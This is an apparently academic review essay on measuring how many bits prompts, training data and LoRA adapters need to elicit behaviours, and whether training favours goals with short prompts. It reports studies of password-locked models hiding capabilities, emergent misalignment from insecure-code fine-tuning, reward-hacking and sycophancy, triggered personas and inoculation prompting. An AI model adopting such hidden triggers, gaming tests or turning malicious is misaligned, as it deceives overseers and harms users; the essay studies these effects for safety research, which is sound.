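A number stored in 16 bits may contain much less than 16 bits of information. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much information adapters store by training them to memorize random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. If the adapted model could encode a sequence in fewer bits, the adapter must have stored the rest.

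On a model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable number, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. A soft prompt of 190 vectors stored only 0.19 bits per number. The vectors that Kuratov and colleagues trained to store text gained 4,866 bits from 4,096 numbers, or about 1.2 bits each, but on a much larger model. The raw size of a soft prompt or adapter therefore does not reliably show how much information it contains.

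Pretraining did not increase this capacity. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapter to a model with random weights and let training adjust the scale of the model's outputs. The adapter stored 3.23 bits per number, slightly more than it did on a pretrained model. Pretraining makes tasks simpler by reducing what an adapter has to encode.

Adapters also store information that the behavior doesn't need. Tan and colleagues trained identical adapters on 2,000 three-digit additions, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning, until both kinds were right about 95 percent of the time. The adapters trained by imitation stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples, and those trained by reinforcement learning stored about 57. This fits Morris and colleagues' explanation, and it shows that two adapters for the same behavior can contain different amounts of information.

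An adapter's capacity also limits how much it can gain from more training data. An adapter of k numbers with b bits each can store at most k × b bits. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) proves that if examples in the prompt improve a model's predictions by more than this, plus an allowance for correcting the model's starting assumptions, no amount of training data will let the adapter match that improvement.

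### Three kinds of program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues put prompts, training examples and adapters on one scale by treating each as part of a computer program. A task T consists of a distribution over inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of reaching score δ, given model weights θ, is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : average score of P on T ≥ δ, when P can read θ }

The information a model contains about the task is C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), the number of bits saved by having the weights. The researchers can't estimate this difference because nobody knows a good short program that performs tasks such as translation without a trained model. They therefore report only the conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), using three kinds of program.

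A prompt program stores a prompt made up of worked examples, sometimes with a written explanation of the task. It compresses the prompt using arithmetic coding and the model's own probabilities, so the prompt's size is its compressed length in bits. When the program runs, it decodes the prompt and places it before every question.

A training program contains a subset of the training examples, and the model compresses each batch of them just before training on it. When the program runs, it decodes the first batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decode the next. Later examples tend to take fewer bits as the model learns the task. The program doesn't need to store the new weights because it recreates them by training.

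An adapter program stores the finished adapter, usually at 16 bits per number. In one variant, training also sets the rank and the number of bits for each layer. The length doesn't include the examples used to train the adapter or the work of finding any of these programs.

Each program also includes a Python script, which took between 2,080 and 8,376 bits depending on the method.

### How short the programs were

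The experiments used SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion. Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K problems. A 4,358-bit program was enough to raise Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43.

Raising Olmo3-32B's GSM8K score by another 6.2 points, to 78.4 percent, took about 275 times as many bits. The total was about 1.2 million bits, the size of a typical image file.

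Prompts gave the best scores among the shortest programs, training subsets in the middle range, and adapters among the longest. A training subset can be a much shorter description of a weight change than the change itself. Earlier work had compressed the effect of fine-tuning to about one bit per weight, which comes to 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. The largest dataset in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments took only 30 million bits.

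Pretraining made good scores possible, but only with long programs. With random weights, Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1 percent on GSM8K, whatever the program. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6 percent with a program of about 5 million bits, but it needed 25 million bits to reach its best score on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as "do not use commas". Pretrained SmolLM3 needed 50 billion bits, or about 6 gigabytes, for its best GSM8K score of 58.4 percent. Post-training moved information about the tasks from the program into the weights, so much shorter programs were enough. SmolLM3 could then reach 82.8 percent on GSM8K, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits gave little further improvement for either model.

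### How loose the bounds are

All these lengths are upper bounds, and some are probably very loose. The 50-billion-bit program for SmolLM3 is about as long as a copy of its 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. Those weights came from fine-tuning on a dataset that takes only 30 million bits. If the training run can be repeated exactly, a program containing the dataset and the training code would produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long. The 50-billion-bit figure therefore reflects the choice of program more than the complexity of grade-school mathematics.

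The post-training data for SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training material for both GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could partly explain why short programs were enough after post-training. The drop in program length is strong evidence that post-training makes the practiced tasks simpler for a model, but weaker evidence about tasks it didn't cover.

In the shortest programs, the script takes up most of the bits. The script for a prompt program took 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program was a prompt program, as its length suggests, its prompt took only 654 bits. The translation prompt would have taken 288. These smaller figures are closer to the information that a user has to add. It makes sense to leave the script out when comparing two prompts, because it is the same for both, but a comparison between a prompt and an adapter has to include it because the two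 need different scripts.

The researchers wrote the task explanations by hand and varied the number of examples, but they didn't use a search program such as GCG, train soft prompts or try TinyLoRA. Ordinary LoRA has a large minimum size, which may be why adapters did best only among long programs. A 208-bit TinyLoRA adapter could compete with a prompt, although Morris and colleagues got their 13-number result with a model that had already been through post-training.

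### What 4,358 bits would buy

The number of tokens, vectors or adapter parameters in a given number of bits depends heavily on the assumed precision. The table converts the length of the whole GSM8K program, and the 654 bits that remain without the script, into these units. It assumes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and soft-prompt vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

| Unit | Bits per unit | Units in 4,358 bits | Units in 654 bits |
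|---|---|---|---|
| Text token, raw | 17 | 256 | 38 |
| Token of ordinary prose, coded | about 3 | about 1,450 | about 220 |
| Soft-prompt vector at 16 bits per number | 65,536 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Soft-prompt vector, by measured information gain | 4,866 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Adapter parameter at 16 bits | 16 | 272 | 40 |
| Adapter parameter, by measured capacity | 2 to 3.4 | 1,280 to 2,180 | 190 to 330 |

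The whole program takes up less than a tenth as many bits as one soft-prompt vector at 16 bits per number, but it contains nearly as much information as Kuratov and colleagues stored in such a vector.

These conversions compare sizes, not abilities. A user can't replace a 256-token prompt with 272 adapter parameters and expect the same behavior.

### A behavior hidden behind a random phrase

Two measures can rank behaviors in opposite orders even when both are in bits. Suppose a developer trains a model to solve mathematics problems well only after one random ten-token phrase, and badly after any other prompt. The shortest working prompt has at most ten tokens, or 170 raw bits, so by prompt length the behavior is simple for this model.

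Someone who doesn't already know the phrase is unlikely to find it. There are about 10^51 phrases of that length, and a search program can't approach the right one gradually, because nine correct tokens work no better than none. Any practical search would therefore wrongly suggest that no short prompt exists. Cosma's definition would also exclude the phrase if it were gibberish, so by that measure the behavior might have a very high complexity or no working prompt at all.

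Fine-tuning may reveal the behavior much more easily. The weights already contain the ability to solve the problems, so training only has to make the model use it without the phrase. Suppose eight worked solutions are enough, and that a second behavior, a house style, takes a 60-token instruction to describe and 1,000 examples to teach. The hidden behavior is simpler by shortest possible prompt and by number of training examples, but the house style is simpler by the shortest prompt that anyone could find.

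*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes a real version of this arrangement. Its models imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a weak one otherwise, and the researchers test whether fine-tuning can recover the strong behavior. The researchers warn that the results depend on how well the lock works, and that abilities hidden in ordinary models may be less prominent than those hidden by a password and so harder to bring out by fine-tuning.

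Reinforcement learning can reward a hidden behavior only if the model sometimes shows it without the phrase that triggers it. Tan and colleagues saw this effect when they planted secret eight-digit numbers in the training data. With imitation, an adapter stored 23.8 of a number's 26.4 bits after the number had appeared 16 times. With reinforcement learning, the model never produced any of the numbers, so it never earned a reward for one and stored nothing. For reinforcement learning, how unlikely a behavior is matters more than the length of a prompt or training subset that would produce it.

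### The same data in a prompt and in training

A model can also learn different things from the same data depending on whether the data is in its prompt or used for fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of invented celebrities. The data put each name before its description, and the model had to give the name when shown the description. With the whole dataset in the prompt, it was right almost every time. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to output names it had been trained to produce in that position.

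The gap was smaller when Lampinen and colleagues tested reversible comparisons between nonsense words, though the prompt still did better. It was also smaller on their larger set of linked facts about 110 categories with nonsense names. Fine-tuning alone gave some correct reversals there, perhaps because other facts in the data supported them. Neither method did well on categories for which the data gave only one fact.

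Much of the gap closed when the model helped write its own training data. Lampinen and colleagues put the data in a prompt, had a model write out reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than putting the original data in the prompt. Under Vergara-Browne and colleagues' accounting, this improvement might barely raise the task complexity, even though it adds many training examples. A program that contains the original data can use the model to generate the inferences again, so it needs only a few more lines of code and a short instruction.

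A later comparison found no general advantage for prompts. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models artificial languages using up to 1,024 example strings. A model passed if it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, including those with only a few errors. Fine-tuning usually did better than prompting on new strings from the same language, and the two did equally well on related languages. These results are compatible with the reversal experiments, since recognizing a pattern of symbols is a different problem from drawing an inference from a stated fact.

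Ghosh and colleagues also compared which strings each method made more probable. The two methods agreed fairly closely when both had partly learned a language, but diverged as they improved. Two programs can therefore meet the same threshold on a test and behave differently elsewhere. In-context learning also varied more between models and depended on which tokens the language used as symbols, so the number of demonstrations needed may change with the symbols even if the grammar doesn't.

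### How many training examples an instruction replaces

*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) was an early attempt to measure the value of a prompt in training examples. Le Scao and Rush fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large in two ways. One added a new output layer that had to learn the labels from scratch. The other turned each input into a fill-in-the-blank question that the model could answer with a word such as "yes" or "no".

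"How Many Data Points Is a Prompt Worth?" compares how many training examples a model needs to reach the same score with and without a prompt. If the prompted model reaches 80 percent with 100 examples and the other model needs 400, the prompt is worth 300 examples at that score. Averaged over the scores that both models reached, the prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a large dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. It was worth about 750 on yes-or-no questions about a passage and 280 on a smaller inference dataset. On a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was worth −424, meaning the prompted model needed more examples to reach the same score.

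The figures include more than the information in the instruction. Le Scao and Rush replaced the answer words with random first names, so the model had to learn which name stood for which answer. On MNLI, the prompt was still worth about 3,350 examples. Most of its value there came from the fill-in-the-blank format or from avoiding an untrained output layer. On a much smaller inference dataset, the same change reduced the prompt's value from 90 examples to 12, so meaningful answer words mattered far more when data were scarce.

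An instruction can also replace examples when it is part of the training data. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on the source code of short Python functions, then asked for the functions' outputs without showing the code again. For Qwen3-14B, training on one piece of code could work about as well as training on 100 examples of the function being applied.

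The models produced this result only when their training included other functions as well as the code, with both the code and example outputs for those functions, from which they could learn how code relates to behavior. Those examples would add to the length of a training program, although the same examples could be used for many new functions. Even then, the models followed the code less reliably than when it was in the prompt. The number of examples that an instruction replaces therefore depends on what the model has already learned about following instructions, and on whether the instruction is in the prompt or in the training data.

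## What prompt length can say about the goals training selects

If a goal takes few words to prompt, is training more likely to instill it? The inference that it is needs three premises:

1. A behavior with a short prompt has a high prior probability in the pretrained model.
2. Among behaviors that fit the training data, further training tends to select those with a high prior.
3. A model's behavior reveals the goal behind it.

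Suppose that "get the highest grade by any means" takes a shorter prompt than "do what the user would approve of" and that both goals would have earned full marks in training. If the premises hold, the model is more likely to end up seeking grades.

### Short prompts and high priors

A short prompt that produces a behavior is weak evidence that the behavior has a high prior probability, since Bhargava and colleagues made some of a model's least likely next tokens the most likely with prompts of four tokens or fewer. Under Bayes' rule, a prompt that works sets a minimum for the behavior's prior, but the minimum can be tiny. "You are a malicious, evil assistant." has about 24 coded bits. If the model acts maliciously half the time after this prompt, the prior probability of malice was at least one in 34 million, which is far too low a minimum to suggest that training will favor malice. The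 minimum may not hold for an instruction-tuned model, because post-training teaches it to do what a prompt asks, including things it would almost never do otherwise.

### Inoculation prompting

Experiments with inoculation prompting are relevant to the second premise. In this method, developers add a short request for an unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave the request out when they use the model. Two 2025 papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues.

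Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the examples asked for capitals instead, it often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

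The researchers suggest that the prompt works by making the trait less surprising. A model that has just read a request for Spanish already expects Spanish words, so those words add few bits to the training loss, and training on them changes the weights little. But the prompt has to mean something to the model. In another experiment, the researchers first trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob." That sentence then worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, though it had no such effect before this training. A similar sentence about Alice, which the model had learned to associate with capitals, had a weaker effect.

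Wichers and colleagues tested whether prompts that elicit a trait more strongly before training also suppress it more afterwards. In one setting, they trained a model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right, which also taught the model to agree with users who were wrong. The table shows the correlation between a prompt's initial effect and its success as an inoculation.

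| Unwanted trait | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Writing hostile replies to Reddit posts | Qwen2 7B base | 0.69 |

Stronger prompts tended to work better, but the correlations include neutral and unrelated instructions, so they partly reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts. There were also clear exceptions. Three instructions made the Gemma model highly agreeable but worked poorly as inoculations, and changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made that prompt much less effective. In a fifth case, the coding task with a Qwen2 base model, no prompt elicited the trait before training, yet the prompts still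 reduced it afterward.

Wichers and colleagues also offer a simple formula for the level of the trait after training:

T_after = T_before + k (T_data − T_prompt)

Here T_before is the original model's level without the prompt, T_prompt is its level with the prompt, T_data is the level in the training data, and k is the share of the change that remains when the prompt is removed. Suppose T_before is 5 out of 100, T_data is 90 and k is 1. A prompt that elicits a level of 10 leaves the trained model at 85, whereas one that elicits 70 leaves it at 25. Across 32 combinations of traits and prompts tested on GPT-4.1 mini, k was consistently close to 1. The formula also helps to explain why a model inoculated against playfulness, using answers that were both playful and empathetic, failed to learn empathy too. A plausible reason is that playful answers tend to be empathetic.

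Some of the effect may have nothing to do with what the prompt requests. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) point out that a model can learn to show a trait only when some fixed text is present, even if the text is arbitrary, so removing the text removes the trait. They could not determine the size of this effect, which seems to depend strongly on the setup. It can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated prompts did much worse in both of the original papers. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* used three base models with 6.9 billion weights. Strong inoculation reduced broad misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent, and prompts that requested the trait did better than placebo prompts.

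These experiments vary how strongly a prompt elicits a trait, not the length of the shortest prompt that does so. They support the idea that training mainly changes what the model doesn't already predict. They don't show that training will select a trait with a short prompt over an alternative. If anything, a short working prompt makes a trait easier to prevent, because developers can use that prompt to inoculate against it.

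Training can instill a trait that is hard to prompt. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on French text encoded in a letter-shifting cipher, which it could not write on request. Ordinary fine-tuning began to teach it the cipher anyway. A quality score for the decoded French rose from near 0 with 5,000 examples to above 0.20 with 50,000. Inoculation prompts did not prevent this, but a frozen adapter that already produced the unwanted trait did when it was attached during training and removed afterwards. The same approach worked for hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write, and for flattery in a base model that followed instructions unreliably. An adapter may therefore be able to encode a trait that no known prompt elicits, and training can instill that trait if the data require it. A preference for simple behaviors can matter only when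 several behaviors fit the data about equally well.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment offers a test of that kind. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) recounts the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The training data fitted both a broad rule, "act maliciously", and a narrow one, "write insecure code when asked for code, and otherwise behave normally". The broad rule is shorter in English, and the model moved toward it.

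Inoculation results suggest that a short description captures much of the behavior that spreads beyond the training task. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training datasets of insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Misalignment on unrelated questions fell sharply in all three, but the models still showed the narrow behavior without the prompt. Riché, Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which inoculation removed 75 to 90 percent of the misalignment that came from cheating on tasks in production reinforcement learning.

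The broad solution can also require only a fairly small change to the weights. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with a single rank-1 adapter. But even a rank-1 adapter has thousands of numbers, so it is large enough to encode many narrow rules as well. To show that training selects the broad rule because it requires a smaller change, one also has to know the size of the smallest change that produces only the narrow behavior. Soligo and colleagues compared broad and narrow misalignment in 2026 and argued that the broad kind is easier to induce. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues mention greater stability as one possible reason why models generalize broadly.

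Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the models acquire a general evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they used the model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training example. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, and the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A persona that applied everywhere would not have produced this pattern.

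For four models trained on insecure code, the average correlation on a broader set of prompts was −0.75. When Li and colleagues instead told the original models to be evil, it was −0.08, and with eight demonstrations of evil answers it was +0.43. An Olmo model, however, had nearly the same correlation whether the researchers trained it or told it to be evil. When the researchers rewrote training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent. These results suggest that the short phrase "evil persona" leaves out much of what the models learned.

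Training also stops selecting the broad rule once the data contain evidence against it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate was 25.0 percent when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. The model had learned something closer to "be malicious when the context looks like code", which takes longer to describe than the broad rule. The 10 percent of examples that were ordinary conversations were enough to outweigh any advantage the broad rule had from being simpler.

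Demonstrations in a prompt can produce a similar spread, but only in some models. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless financial or sports advice, then asked it 64 other questions. The same text appeared either as previous answers for the model to continue or as documents for it to consult. Averaged over ten sets of examples, misaligned answers were 30.0 percentage points more common with demonstrations than with documents for finance, and 31.6 points more common for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1 percent. Results were similar for questions unrelated to money, danger or health.

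The same researchers found a smaller effect in Grok 4.1 and none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Several open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. Yet Li and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights. A model's resistance to demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that training on similar material would be safe, and predictions of what training will do based on the number of demonstrations needed could be badly wrong.

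### Two goals that produce the same behavior

All the prompt-based measures depend on the model's outputs for a set of test inputs. If two goals require the same output on all of those inputs, any prompt that passes the test for one goal also passes for the other, so the two goals have the same measured complexity.

One could instead compare the lengths of two sentences that state the goals, but a model may give the same answers when prompted with "get the highest grade by any means" as with "do what the user would approve of". To find out whether a sentence gave the model one goal rather than the other, one needs an input on which the goals call for different answers.

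In Wichers and colleagues' mathematics data, the user was always right, so "check the answer and report the result" and "tell the user the answer is correct" both fitted every example. The researchers could distinguish the rules only by testing the model on users who were wrong. Even then, a model that agrees less often with wrong answers has not necessarily acquired the goal of giving correct answers. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a similar task designed to prevent shortcuts, inoculation rarely led the model to genuinely correct the user's mistake.

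More test inputs help only if they include cases where the goals conflict. If two goals differ on one input in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37 percent chance of containing none of those cases. A much larger difference could go undetected with a threshold of 95 percent, because a model could fail on up to one input in twenty and still pass.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and scored as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. But when a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. When it was asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3 percent were. Measuring complexity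 on the standard questions alone would not have shown that this model had learned anything harmful.

### A prompted role and a trained disposition

A role given by a prompt and a disposition learned in training can produce the same behavior but differ in how long they last. A role may disappear as soon as the prompt changes. When Liu and colleagues instructed Gemini to continue the harmful examples, it gave misaligned answers 40 to 56 percent of the time. When they added a system message telling it to treat the examples as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in any condition was misaligned.

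A trained disposition can survive further training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. When given a coding prompt, the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave none with the same prompt. The remaining effect is small and would have been hard to detect without the coding prompt.

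Inoculated models lie somewhere between these cases, because training has tied the disposition to a prompt. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice, each with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the training prompt.

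Training can even make a behavior easier to prompt while reducing how often it appears by default. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it a Hitler persona after a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler 31 percent of the time when given that instruction. Other copies were inoculated with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and in seven of ten training runs, the persona then appeared in at most 1 percent of answers when the model received the formatting instruction alone. Adding the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100 percent in the nine runs where inoculation had worked. Adding "When roleplaying, be funny!" instead had no effect in some runs but raised the rate to 90 percent in others.

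A prompt's wording is a limited guide to the behavior it will trigger. Kwon and colleagues compared the activations from each test prompt with those from the inoculated training examples. For the 7-billion-weight models, similarity in activations correlated at 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, while similarity in wording correlated at 0.67. In a test that involved writing in capital letters, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. The study suggests that a search limited to prompts that look dangerous would miss some that trigger the behavior, though it doesn't show that similar activations cause the behavior.

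### Which model to measure

The complexity of a goal depends on the model that receives the prompt, so a goal that needs only a short prompt in a post-trained model may need a long one in its base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that post-training greatly shortened the programs needed for mathematics and instruction following. The Qwen2 base model did not follow any of Wichers and colleagues' requests to cheat on coding tests. But a base model may need a prompt written as the beginning of a document, so this result doesn't show that cheating was complex for it.

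O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, gave a single new token the meaning of a long description. They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron base model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly in contexts marked by the new token and normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model fine-tuned with the same system prompt but not trained on the documents. On broader tests, the rates were 17 and 41 percent.

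The token is very short as a prompt only because the extra training stored its meaning in the weights. The method also did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights. Ordinary inoculation prompting was better at preventing risky advice and did about equally well on the broader tests.

To predict what a stage of training will select, one should measure the model that enters that stage. If a short prompt is enough to make a post-trained model honest, that may only show that post-training taught honesty. Measuring the base model avoids this circularity, but base models follow instructions poorly, which makes the shortest prompt harder to find.

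### Ranking goals by description length

Writers on alignment forums have argued on theoretical grounds that training is likely to favor goals with short descriptions. In their account, further training adds a goal as a small program that refers to concepts the pretrained network already has, such as approval and grades. References to concepts the network uses more often are shorter. If each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, a goal whose program is 20 bits shorter than another's starts out about a million times as probable. Prompt length then seems to be a rough estimate of how many bits these references take.

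This argument assumes that the network stores its programs compactly and that training selects by length alone among the programs that fit the data. Even people who use the argument doubt that current networks work this way. Gradient descent makes small changes to the existing weights, so it may reach a longer program before a shorter one that requires a larger change. It is also unclear which measure of simplicity best describes real networks. Candidates include description length and the share of possible weight settings that produce a given behavior.

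A goal that is easy to describe in a prompt may be hard to train into every response. When a prompt states the goal, the model can use its ability to follow instructions, but a trained goal has to guide the model even when no instruction mentions it.

The choice of units makes precise predictions even less reliable. An extra token of ordinary prose adds about 3 bits, which would make a goal 8 times less probable under the halving rule, but counting the same token as 17 raw bits would make the goal about 130,000 times less probable. Small changes in wording can also have effects that length doesn't capture. In Tan, Woodruff and colleagues' experiments with insecure code, prompts that mentioned malice prevented almost all emergent misalignment, and prompts that mentioned only being evil worked somewhat less well.

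Unlike the theoretical argument, prompt-based measurements provide evidence about a particular model. If a short prompt makes the model meet a specification on many new inputs, its weights must already contain most of what the behavior requires, although this doesn't show how much the weights would have to change in training.

A direct test would start with a dataset that fits two rules equally well, such as the mathematics problems with users who are always right. Before training a model on this dataset, researchers could search for the shortest prompt that makes it follow each rule, using test inputs on which the rules differ. They could then train many copies without those inputs and see which rule each copy follows when the user is wrong. Prompt length would be a useful predictor if, across many pairs of rules, the copies usually followed the rule with the shorter prompt, and if it added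 information to existing predictors, such as the distances that Li and colleagues measured before training.
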